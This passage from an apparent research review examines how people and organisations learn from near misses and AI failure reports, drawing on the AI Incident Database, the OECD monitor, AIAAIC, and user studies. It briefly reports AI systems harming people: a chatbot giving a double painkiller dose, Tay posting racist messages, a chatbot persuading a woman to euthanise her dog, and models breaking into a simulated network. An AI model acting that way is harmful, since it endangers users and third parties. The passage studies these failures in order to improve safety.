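Failure stories usually end badly, which makes the danger hard to overlook, but people can take the good ending of a near miss as proof that nothing is wrong. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations and managers treat near misses as successes and therefore feel safer after them. In one experiment, the researchers gave two groups the same figures on how often a failure occurred, and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group tended to take more risk. Dillon and Tinsley argue that the near misses lowered the risk people felt, which they distinguish from the risk people calculated.

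Tinsley offers an explanation similar to the attribution account of the surgeons. In an interview quoted in Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012), Tinsley suggests that people protect their egos by assuming that past outcomes came from what they controlled, not from chance. For example, a driver who gets home safely after three drinks credits good driving.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin then showed that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Their research, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) highlighted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, covered hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and made riskier choices. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to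 take precautions.

A reporter could write the painkiller story from earlier either way. One version might read, "A customer came in with the wrong dose in mind after asking a chatbot. The pharmacist noticed and explained the correct dose." Another might read, "A customer was about to take double the safe dose for a week. He happened to mention it at the counter. If he had already had the tablets at home, nobody would have stopped him." Both accounts are accurate, but the first suggests that pharmacists catch such mistakes, while the second suggests that this man was lucky.

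A reader may reasonably feel safer after the first version, because a near miss provides information about the safeguard as well as the hazard. Suppose a reader initially thinks that a chatbot gives a dangerous dose to 1 user in 10,000 and that pharmacists catch half of these errors. The expected harm is then 0.5 cases per 10,000 users. After reading the story, the reader decides that dangerous doses are ten times as common. The expected harm doubles to 1 case per 10,000 if the reader now thinks pharmacists catch 90 per cent of the errors, but falls to 0.1 if the reader thinks they catch 99 per cent.

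The second conclusion is a mistake if the catch depended on luck. Tinsley and colleagues define near misses as events in which chance prevented the disaster, and in those cases a good outcome is no reason to trust the safeguard. Readers who already have painkillers at home have even more reason to worry, because no pharmacist will check their dose. For them, the useful fact in the story is how often the chatbot is wrong.

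Evidence from airlines suggests that this also matters outside the laboratory. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American airlines' safety records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines' safety improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines'. It also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This finding helps explain why ASRS analysts have to screen reports for hazards instead of leaving each airline to notice them.

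The wide-ranging 2018 review *Opportunity, Motivation, and Ability to Learn from Failures and Errors* describes the broader problem as noisy outcomes. The result of a procedure doesn't always match its quality, so people who judge a procedure by one result will often draw the wrong lesson. With AI, a bad procedure ends well whenever somebody skips a check and the answer turns out to be correct.

### People who knew and did nothing

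In 2017, hackers stole personal details of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American company that keeps records of how people borrow and repay money. The breach was front-page news. People could freeze their credit files, which makes it hard for a thief to take out a loan in their name. Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues (2018) interviewed 24 consumers for *"I've Got Nothing to Lose"*. Many knew about the breach and were worried, but few knew whether it affected them, and fewer still had done anything to protect themselves.

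People failed to protect themselves mainly for reasons other than lack of awareness. Protective measures took time and sometimes money, and some states still allowed credit bureaus to charge for a freeze. People also thought they were unlikely targets or put off acting until something bad happened. Twenty-four interviews can't show how common each reason was nationally, but they do show that some people took the first steps from report to safety and then stopped. More coverage of the breach would have done little to help someone who already knew about it and didn't want to pay for a freeze.

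Organisations can also fail to act on reports of other people's failures. Hirsch's *HARD LESSONS* describes the deaths of two Kansas City firefighters, John Mesh and Larry Leggio, when a wall collapsed during a fire in October 2015. The fire department then adopted a policy on collapse zones, the areas around a burning building where firefighters should not go. A federal safety institute had been urging every department to adopt one for nearly two decades and had issued repeated bulletins about collapses elsewhere.

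Hirsch, a consultant, tells the story as an example of a failure to learn, so we can't tell from it how many other departments read the same bulletins and acted. But it shows that a department can have the warning, the cause and a workable precaution, and still not act until it has had deaths of its own.

The department changed its policy after its own loss, though the surgeons' results might have led one to expect otherwise. But organisations can learn in ways that individuals can't. KC and colleagues note that studies of organisations disagree about whether failure or success teaches more. Madsen and Desai (2010), for example, found that organisations launching rockets learned more from failures than from successes, and most from the biggest failures. KC and colleagues speculate that big failures may get managers fired. In that case, the organisation's performance could improve even if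 the person who made the mistake had learned nothing, because the replacement would have watched the failure happen.

### When did learning occur?

The people who learned in these studies usually had a task much like the one that had gone wrong. The surgeons were doing the same operation as their colleagues, and the firefighters were training for the job that the commander in the story had done badly. People apply a lesson less readily to a case that looks different. Neal, Godley and colleagues (2006), in *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, told trainees about conditions under which a decision rule would not work. The trainees fixated on those conditions and became worse at spotting others. A reader of the painkiller story could miss the danger with cough syrup in the same way.

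A known cause also helps, as research on Formula One suggests. Lapre and Cravey (2022), in *When Success Is Rare and Competitive*, studied learning in a setting where, unlike in surgery, success is rare, using more than 21,000 results from 1950 to 2017, each for one driver in one race. Luce (2022) reports in *New Study Identifies How Formula One Drivers Learn From Success and Failure* that drivers were 1.8 per cent more likely to win the next race after a teammate's win and 1.9 per cent more likely after their own car broke down. They did not improve after their own crashes and collisions.

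When a car breaks down, the team reviews sensor data to find the faulty part, but after a collision the drivers can blame each other. Lapré told Luce that learning is much more likely after an objective analysis of the root cause. The surgeons also failed to improve after their own failures, so in both studies people learned poorly from mistakes they might have to answer for.

The studies differ on success. The drivers learned from a teammate's wins, but the surgeons learned nothing detectable from their colleagues' successes. One plausible reason is that rare outcomes are more informative. Only one of about twenty drivers wins a race, whereas about 97 per cent of the surgical patients survived. If this is the reason, failures should be more informative than successes for any AI tool that is usually right.

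Knowing the cause of a failure helps people little unless they can do something about it. The coffee-shop story recommends a specific step, market research, and people can turn on two-factor authentication in a few minutes. Freezing a credit file is also a specific step, but it was enough trouble that many people didn't bother. None of these studies varied how much trouble the precaution was while keeping the story the same, so the evidence that this matters comes mainly from the reasons people gave for doing nothing.

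Closeness to the person who failed seems to matter too, though the evidence is hard to interpret. In the surgical study, failures at other hospitals had no detectable effect on a surgeon's results. Surgeons may care more about what happens to someone they work with. They may also never have heard about the deaths at other hospitals, in which case publicity could have helped them. The airlines that improved after other airlines' accidents offer some support for publicity, since newspapers covered those accidents widely.

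For ordinary people, such as the computer users Rader and colleagues surveyed, hearing about a failure from someone they know may make it feel closer than a news story does. A man who ignores an article about a stranger's painkillers may listen when his sister brings it up, particularly if she knows which medicines he has.

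## Which AI failures become public, and what do the reports tell a reader?

The surgeons, firefighters and racing teams had ready access to failures that resembled their own work. Most people hear about AI failures from strangers, so what they can learn depends on which failures become public and how much the reports explain. Researchers who study these failures mostly rely on three public collections.

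### Three collections

The AI Incident Database started in 2018 as a spreadsheet. McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of them, and took aviation's accident records as a model. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document. Human editors then decide whether it describes a new event. If it doesn't, they file it under an existing incident number, along with reports of later lawsuits and apologies. Incident 3, for example, covers the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 and had 18 reports by 2020.

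The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). By September, its incident numbers had reached 1,697 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). The database reports more than 400,000 active users in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many of them faced the hazards they read about.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot moving dangerously counts if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if it detects the problem and shuts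 itself down.

The case the pharmacist caught probably passes that test. If the man had instead checked the leaflet in the packet and ignored the chatbot, editors would normally treat the wrong dose as a product error or an "issue", their term for a harm that has yet to occur. They treat a lawyer's draft the same way if someone spots the invented citations before filing. The rule excludes trivial errors from the database, but also many cases in which an ordinary check worked.

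The OECD's monitor is much larger because software selects its entries. OECD figures from late 2026 count about 18,700 incidents and hazards. The monitor draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 English-language articles a day, according to OECD's *Event Registry data*. Language models sort events involving AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They classify each event from a summary, then check the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label among those articles. Another model writes the entry from three of the articles. The OECD says the system analyses about 1,000 AI events a day, but its methodology gives the number of resulting entries as 10 in one place and 30 in another.

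The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that the software is likely to mistake later articles for a separate event. An investigation that explains the failure six months later may therefore never be added to the entry that describes the harm.

The models don't always apply the OECD's narrow definition of an incident correctly. In OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), an automatic system safely landed a plane whose pressurisation had failed. The monitor labelled this an AI incident, with a machine-written explanation that the definition covers "harm or its prevention", although the OECD's definition doesn't mention prevention.

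The third collection is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became a public resource. It had more than 1,000 entries, according to an older description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. Anyone can submit a case for review. AIAAIC is particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm, or where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*.

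AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis (quoted in Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*). A mistake that one person catches and never mentions doesn't meet that definition, even if others could learn a lot from it.

### How failures drop out of sight

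Suppose the man with the bad back already had the tablets at home, took double the safe dose for a week and felt sick. Unless he or a doctor linked the sickness to the chatbot, nobody would know the chatbot had failed. Even if he made the link, he might be too embarrassed to tell anyone. If he told a reporter, the paper might turn the story down because it had run a similar one last month.

People are most likely to notice harm that is sudden and has an obvious victim. Li and colleagues point out that collections built around single events miss damage that accumulates, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. Some harms may not be visible in any one person. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems, which may affect thousands of people without identifiably injuring any of them.

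Some failures also stay private because the people involved don't want to disclose them. Workers and students often hide their use of AI when they aren't supposed to be using it, so Li and colleagues expect few reports of such use even if it is common. Someone misled by a forbidden chatbot would have to admit to using it in order to warn others. Companies also have reasons to stay silent, including legal liability.

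An outlet also has to want the story. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that the press favours surprising or controversial events. The AI Incident Database includes, for example, a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Paeth and colleagues observe that even a small rate of hallucination in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people, but a newspaper has little reason to report the same routine error each time it happens.

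Many reported failures also involve well-known companies. Richards and colleagues found that one or more of 16 large technology companies had built or operated the system in 35 per cent of the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Those companies' enormous numbers of users could explain this share without any press bias. Still, a small firm's faulty hiring tool could harm each applicant as much as a large company's and get no press coverage.

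A published story enters the AI Incident Database only if someone submits it. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most prolific are current or former editors. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. McGregor had expected the number of reports on an incident to indicate public interest in it, but the number depends heavily on how long one person kept searching.

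Near misses make up a smaller share of public AI incident reports than of aviation or hospital reports. In an early coding of 100 incidents, the AI Incident Database classified 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Even if all the unclear cases were near misses, near misses would make up 59 per cent of the incidents, well below the 82 per cent that were harmless in the hospital study described earlier. The two used different definitions, but one would expect this gap when most reports come from the press instead of staff.

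The people who run the collections acknowledge these problems. Atherton and McGregor warn that their database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to under-represent harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm that occurs as "ordinary administration". The OECD says that its entries probably cover only a subset of incidents and that it doesn't independently verify the news reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, says that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

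Changes in coverage are just as hard to interpret. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds some gaining and others losing their share of attention. A theme can lose share because the harm has become rarer, because editors have tired of it, or because another theme has grown faster.

How much this bias matters depends on the reader. An engineer may need only one good example. McGregor cites a woman in China who was publicly shamed for jaywalking after a camera system recognised her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Anyone building image recognition for a self-driving car can add bus advertisements that show people to their tests without knowing how often such errors happen. But a chatbot user deciding which answers to check needs to know roughly how often each kind of answer is wrong,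 which none of the three collections can show.

### Stories about other people's misuse

The selection also affects which hazards readers hear about. Li and colleagues went through the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand and found 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. For each incident, they recorded the harm, the people affected and every contributing failure.

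Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40 per cent. Many of these involved deepfakes, which are convincing fakes of real people. Hallucination contributed to 56 incidents, or 11 per cent. Only 23 involved someone failing to properly review AI output in work that requires professional training or standards. Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system, such as a woman whose neighbour made fake nude pictures of her.

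Someone who reads widely about AI failures will therefore come across many that more careful use of a chatbot would not have prevented. Reading about them may still be useful, because a family that knows about voice-cloning scams can agree to hang up and call back on a known number. But that precaution doesn't help with a wrong painkiller dose. Li and colleagues suspect that the press over-reports cases like deepfakes, so the figures don't show that malice is more common than error in everyday use.

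The reports also often lacked detail. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers coded the worst plausible outcome. For example, a chatbot had persuaded a woman to have her dog put down. The researchers treated her decision as a mistake, although the report didn't establish whether it was.

### Four entries, checked for a usable lesson

Four entries from 2026, covering different hazards, illustrate what a reader might take from such reports, though they are not a representative sample. This check uses only what a visitor sees first, either the title and opening lines of the news report on the AI Incident Database's front page or the summary in the OECD's monitor. The full articles may explain more.

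| Entry | What the user did | Why the system failed | How to recognise the situation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, 1695: an AI scribe added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record | Partly: the patient agreed to AI transcription | No, beyond the remark that AI doesn't always hear correctly | Partly: an appointment that AI transcribes | No |
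| AI Incident Database, 1697: a California police officer used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her partners | Yes | No malfunction; nothing on why controls didn't stop him | No | No |
| OECD, July 2026: Australia's online safety regulator said technology platforms were underusing tools that detect child sexual abuse | Yes: the platforms made too little use of the tools | No malfunction; no reason for the underuse | No | Only for platforms, by implication |
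| OECD, December 2026: AI-driven cyberattacks in the UK and Canada | No | No | No | No |

The medical scribe entry comes closest to a usable lesson, though readers would have to work out the precaution themselves. A patient could decide to ask to see the notes after an appointment, and a doctor could conclude that someone should read them before they enter the record. Readers also can't tell from the opening lines whether the doctor had checked the note, so a doctor who already checks every note can't know whether that would have been enough.

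The cyberattack entry is the least helpful. It covers both a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network and a real disruption to Canadian government services. Someone responsible for a hospital's computers would learn that such attacks are possible, but not how the attackers got in or which defence failed.

This lack of advice is partly deliberate. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor ask editors for a description of about 500 characters that covers the event, the AI's role, the harm and any important response. They tell editors to leave out analysis and any technical claim that the sources don't establish. This restriction is sensible when an entry makes allegations about a named company and the editor's only source is a news story. Editors also name the developer, the organisation using the system and those harmed, but the form has no field for precautions. An editor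 can therefore follow every rule and still produce an entry that warns readers about a harm without telling them how to avoid it.

### Who knows the cause?

In 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging public responses from developers and deployers, hoping to collect accounts of what had gone wrong and what had changed. Richards and colleagues examined all 163 reports with that tag, which covered 48 incidents. Only five met the database's own definition of an official response, and apparently no developer or deployer had submitted any of the 163 directly.

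One of the five was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the company behind a security robot that hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. According to Richards and colleagues, the official responses promised improvement without explaining what the organisation had learned or would do differently. A reader of the database would find only these five explanations, though companies may have published better ones that nobody submitted.

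Many of the other tagged reports recorded public reactions. After fake nude images of female students circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, editors tagged 21 reports on how parents, the school, the police and lawmakers responded. The principal promised to raise awareness, and politicians proposed new laws. Richards and colleagues argue that such reports are the database's real value, because they document how a society decides who should answer for a new kind of harm. They may be right, but reports of demands and promises don't show that anyone at another school avoided the same harm.

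Public reports are more detailed where an official investigator has the power to examine the company involved. Carl Macrae, the critic of hospital reporting, studied the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car and identified 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to the company's organisation and culture. Richards and colleagues note that he could do this because transport regulators had published their investigations, and that most incidents in the database have no published investigation.

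At a workshop run by the US standards agency NIST, presenters from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) suggested a mandatory, federally overseen collection of first-hand, validated reports. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. First-hand reports should fill some of the gaps, but Paeth and colleagues caution that even developers may not know what happened, because a customer may have altered the system or nobody may have logged what the user typed and how the AI replied.

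## Do readers of AI incident reports learn about the hazards?

An incident report that leaves out the cause might still make readers more careful. Nobody appears to have tested this by randomly assigning people to read about an AI failure and then counting their mistakes. But researchers have had students study the AI Incident Database, shown past failures to people building AI applications, and shown the general public maps, cards and expert comments about AI's risks. They mostly measured people's beliefs and rarely their behavior.

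### Eighty minutes with the database

*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) begins with failures that companies had repeated. For example, Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. Feffer and colleagues suspected that many developers had never heard of the earlier cases, so they designed a class to teach students about some of them. They tried it in the first session of a graduate course on AI and society that two of them helped to teach.

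Each student read summaries of ten incidents, chose one that caught their attention, and noted who was responsible, who suffered and how it ended. Teams of four then looked for a recent incident that the database had missed and submitted a report on it. Students filled in one questionnaire before the 80-minute session and another within three days after it. Thirty-six students answered at least one questionnaire, and 30 answered both. There was no control group.

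Two-thirds said the database had made them more motivated to take the course, and nobody reported a drop in motivation. Both questionnaires also asked which value was most urgent to address for responsible AI use. The table shows the choices of the 30 students who answered both.

| Most urgent value | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
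| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

Twelve of the 30 students changed their answer, on balance towards safety and accountability. If the class had made no difference, a shift at least this large would occur 22 per cent of the time by one statistical test and 34 per cent by another. Feffer and colleagues call these figures "somewhat close" to the usual 5 per cent threshold, but both are more than four times as high. They are right that such tests need far more than 30 students.

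Even a clear shift would only have been a change in attitude. A student who now ranks safety first among the field's priorities may still release a chatbot without testing its medical answers. After the class, one student wrote that they weren't sure what developers could do, technically, to promote these values. Neither questionnaire asked students to recall an incident or to spot the same danger in an unfamiliar system.

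The written answers come closer to showing hazard awareness. One student had not realised that entertainment venues use facial recognition until they read that Radio City Music Hall had turned away lawyers. At least six students reported new worries about generative AI, including one who had just heard of a voice-copying tool. By their own account, these students had learned of a danger from somebody else's experience.

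Feffer and colleagues warn against generalising from one class at one university, mostly of science and engineering students who had chosen an ethics course. The students may have wanted to help, because they knew their teachers were running the study. They also discussed the incidents with each other, which may have changed their minds as much as the database did.

The database may also have passed on its biases to the students. Of the 31 incidents they picked, 16 concerned safety. Feffer and colleagues suggest that students gave more priority to safety because they saw so many malfunctions, such as car accidents, and to accountability because so few of the people responsible had faced consequences. If that explanation is right, the students were partly learning what journalists find worth reporting. Safety may well deserve to come first, but the database can't show that because it over-represents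 spectacular events.

Before the class, students also named an AI application that excited them and one that worried them, and explained how they had heard of each. They had mostly learned about the exciting ones from courses and research. For the worrying ones, they mentioned social media or personal encounters 26 times and educational sources only 12 times. So public accounts were already reaching these future developers, who were hearing mainly about the benefits of AI at their university.

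Richards and colleagues list the study among only "a handful of cases" in which anyone had used incident data to learn more than how a particular system failed. They also say it improved students' understanding of AI harms, which slightly overstates the evidence, because the students reported better understanding but nobody tested it. No follow-up with a control group seems to have been published.

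### Incidents shown while people build

Students may not build an AI product for years after such a class. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that shows incidents to people while they are building one. The tool works alongside the software in which people write prompts, the instructions that turn a general-purpose language model into, say, a maths tutor. It searches the AI Incident Database for news articles that resemble the prompt and displays them next to possible uses and harms suggested by a language model.

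The timing could help because developers see the story when they need it, instead of having to remember it from months ago. They can also still change the design easily, or drop it, before anybody depends on the product. They may well need the reminder. In an early design study with ten Google employees, three of the four experts in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six said so.

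The main study involved 42 Google employees, most of them software engineers or product managers. They first listed the harms that an email summariser might cause. Then they examined a system for detecting toxic comments, with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a document that combined a Microsoft guide with a published list of types of harm. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, all 42 listed the harms that an article summariser might cause, without any aid.

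On average, participants who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first, those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. Everyone worked unaided in the final task, so the Farsight users had applied something they had learned to a new system. None of the other studies here comes as close to testing whether a reader of the painkiller story would see the same danger with cough syrup. But an article summariser is much like an email summariser, and the participants moved from one to the other almost immediately.

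The readers' lists of harms became longer, but there is no sign that they became better. Seven raters judged how likely and how severe each harm was, and neither average changed detectably. Agreement among the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The incident reports may have contributed little to the result. Both versions of Farsight showed them with the machine-written uses and harms, so the study can't separate their effects. Participants also rated the incident panel lower than the other features. Some said the articles weren't relevant to their prompt or would take too long to read. In the early design study, a panel of related incidents averaged 3.3 out of 5 for helpfulness, while a panel of the latest incidents averaged 2.4, the lowest of 15 ideas. The ten employees cared more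 about whether an incident resembled their work than about how recent it was, whereas most people come across AI failures because they are news.

A relevant report doesn't help if the reader doesn't see how it applies to their own system. While participants worked on the toxic-comment detector, Farsight often showed them a report about bias in software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Some realised straight away that their detector could be biased in the same way, but others passed over the report. For a maths tutor, the tool showed articles about chatbots that hallucinate, and two participants found these too general to be useful. They may have known about hallucination already, but the hazard does apply to a tutor built on the same kind of model, which can invent a step in a proof.

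Wang and colleagues did not vary when people saw the incidents, so the effect of timing remains a reasonable guess. They could have tested it by showing one group the incidents a week before the work and another group the same incidents during it.

The study also did not track whether participants acted differently afterward. Several suggested precautions unprompted, such as letting people appeal if the detector removed their comment, and one said they would reconsider whether to build the product at all. Three participants complained that Farsight gave them no way to prevent the harms it listed, and another said that it was "kind of adding anxiety". Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources.

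### Maps, cards and comments for the public

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) argue in *Atlas of AI Risks* that the AI Incident Database is too technical to show non-developers how AI might affect their lives. They built an interactive map of 138 uses of facial recognition, from unlocking a phone to tracking people in public. For each use, the map lists benefits, risks and some ways to reduce those risks.

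Bogucka and colleagues tested the Atlas on 140 Americans. Half used the Atlas, and half used a dashboard modelled on existing displays of AI risks. In the Atlas group, 53 per cent agreed that the tool had helped them understand both the risks and the benefits, compared with 32 per cent in the dashboard group. Atlas users also rated their tool easier to use (68 against 50 on a standard 100-point scale) and spent longer exploring it. The researchers interpret the extra time as engagement, though it may partly reflect how much there was to read.

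These mostly measure whether people will look at information about risk, which belongs to the first step, and how well they think they understood it. Participants wrote an email to policymakers about facial recognition before using the tool and another afterwards, so the researchers could have checked whether the second email described the risks more accurately. The published results cover ratings, comments and time instead.

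The version they tested didn't contain incident reports either, because a language model had proposed the 138 uses. Bogucka and colleagues later made a version from 649 incident descriptions in the AI Incident Database, which they condensed into 379 uses of AI. For example, they combined 53 descriptions involving driverless taxis and delivery vehicles into a single entry. The new version offers precautions, which the database's own entries usually lack. But combining the descriptions removes the people and the bad outcomes, which probably help readers pay attention, judging by the research on failure stories. Bogucka and colleagues report no user test of this version.

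The risk cards described earlier, which Zhou and colleagues gave to 384 people, included concrete examples of bad chatbot replies. The researchers took these examples from academic lists of risks, not from published incidents. They measured participants' trust and also asked them to write down their thoughts. The written answers help explain why the cards made people warier without making them more confident about when to use a chatbot.

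Many participants already knew that chatbots make mistakes but hadn't known what the mistakes look like. One wrote that they "did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts", and another had thought some of the replies were fine until the card explained the problem. These people learned something from a specific example that they had not learned from a general warning.

Other readers didn't take the third step, which is believing that the hazard applies to them. One thought they already knew the risks, so they worried only about other users. Another paid $20 a month for ChatGPT and assumed the bad replies came from a worse product. Many of those who took the warning seriously resolved to verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

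The effect also depended on what people already knew about AI. Participants who did worst on a two-question knowledge test trusted chatbots most at the outset, and the cards reduced their trust more. Only those with more knowledge became more confident about when to use a chatbot. The researchers looked for several such patterns and found only a few, so this result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, failure reports will most improve the judgment of readers who already understand roughly how a chatbot works, and may only worry other readers.

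Zhou and colleagues measured trust within minutes, but a field experiment in early 2023 gives some idea of whether such effects last. Researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rate the tone of eight expert comments. The researchers randomly gave each worker comments mostly about the benefits of AI, mostly about its harms, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer sent the workers a survey on the use of algorithms in government, and 1,502 people completed it.

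The comments still changed some answers. Workers who had read about harms were 8 percentage points less likely than the fashion group to support letting an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who had read about benefits were 12 points more likely to support it. The comments had little effect on answers to other questions, such as those about parole.

However, none of the workers read a failure report. The comments about harms were general predictions, for example that a system designed to ignore race could still discriminate by using people's neighbourhoods. That prediction describes a hazard and how it arises, but doesn't report an actual incident. The survey also asked what governments should do, not how the workers would use AI.

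The same experiment compared reading with first-hand experience. An algorithm told some workers that they weren't suited to a better-paid job, and a human manager told others the same. Workers rejected by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on algorithms in government didn't change. Reading strangers' opinions influenced those views more than being rejected by an algorithm did. This is encouraging for the idea that people can learn from others' experiences, but the comments were about AI's effects on society, which made them more relevant to the survey questions than a decision about one small job.

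### How many people say they check?

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38 per cent of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, and another 51 per cent said they do so selectively. The study was qualitative, so these figures aren't estimates for any country's population.

The participants' explanations are more useful than the percentages. One verified answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", and another went by gut instinct. Checking this way catches clumsy errors but misses most hallucinations, which look like correct answers. The man with the bad back could have followed the same rule, and truthfully said in a survey that he checks answers, without questioning a dose the chatbot stated confidently. Other participants checked when a mistake would have serious consequences, for example in a university essay. Under that rule,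 he would have checked the dose against the leaflet in the packet.

People also don't always think to check the AI's answers while they are working. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) reports interviews with user-experience practitioners, who design and test how people interact with products. Three said it hadn't occurred to them during the task to verify the AI's responses or look for evidence. A survey about awareness would miss this because the question reminds people that AI makes mistakes.

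Researchers haven't agreed on how to ask people about caution. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a survey of students and employees at a university, found no validated set of questions about how people guard against hallucinations, so it used three new ones. They asked whether people avoid chatbots when facts matter, check answers elsewhere, and adjust their prompts to get more reliable replies. The answers were only weakly related, so a single score for caution can hide which of these things a person does.

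Even a perfect survey of awareness couldn't show where the awareness came from. People may learn that chatbots make things up by reading the news, seeing the disclaimer under the chat window, talking to a colleague, or catching a false answer themselves. Two interviewees in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* said they had read news about hallucinations and out-of-date information, and they trusted AI less as a result. But they seem to have concluded that AI was unusable rather than that they should check its answers. Even if a larger survey found that people who follow AI news check more answers, the news might not be the reason, since careful people may read more of it.

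### The missing experiment

Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies of how people handle AI output, most of which involve errors. None of the studies tested whether people check AI output more after reading about a past AI failure. No other experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this either.

Two studies in the review suggest what such an experiment might find. Kıyak and colleagues (2026) showed medical students the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it didn't change how readily they took the chatbot's advice on a diagnosis. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people where a particular AI system tended to fail, and they became better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task. A failure report is more specific than the warning, but it describes a single case, so readers have to work out the pattern themselves. A report could plausibly be as ineffective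 as the warning or as helpful as Cabrera's descriptions, depending on how much it explains.

The experiment would not be especially difficult to run. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study that tracked which sources people visited to check a chatbot's answers, how often they checked, and whether those sources were themselves AI tools. A researcher could randomly assign people to read either the painkiller story or an unrelated story of the same length. A week later, everyone would put the same health questions to a chatbot that gives some wrong answers. Using the same kind of tracking, the researcher would record who opened another source and whether it was also a chatbot, and would count the correct answers that people rejected.

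*The Decision to Verify* acknowledges that some participants may have avoided tracking by using a separate browser window. Still, a manageable sample of about 400 people in each group would give the researcher a good chance of detecting a rise in checking from 40 to 50 per cent.

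## Do people draw the right lesson from an AI failure?

If someone ran that experiment and readers of the painkiller story did check more answers, some might have learned that chatbots get drug doses wrong. Others might have decided that AI can't be trusted, and might also reject a system that helps a hospital read X-rays, which has different faults and may work very well. Both groups would look equally careful in a test that covered only medicines.

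To tell whether people have learned about a specific hazard or come to distrust AI in general, a researcher has to include tasks that the lesson doesn't cover. People who have learned only about the hazard should become warier of asking a chatbot about doses but stay willing to let it translate a menu, while general distrust will make people warier of both. The risk-card experiment measured trust in chatbots for health information as a whole, so it couldn't distinguish people who would stop asking about doses from people who would stop asking about anything medical.

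### From one algorithm to another

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. They tested whether people who read about one government algorithm's failure would expect a different algorithm to fail, and whether people generalise as readily from one official's failure to another official.

Study 1 consisted of three experiments with 707 people, who read articles adapted from real news stories. In one article, Arkansas cut home care for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32 after an algorithm recalculated her hours. Half the participants read that version, and the other half read the same article with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". On a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), the first group then rated how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, and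 the second group rated a person doing the same job.

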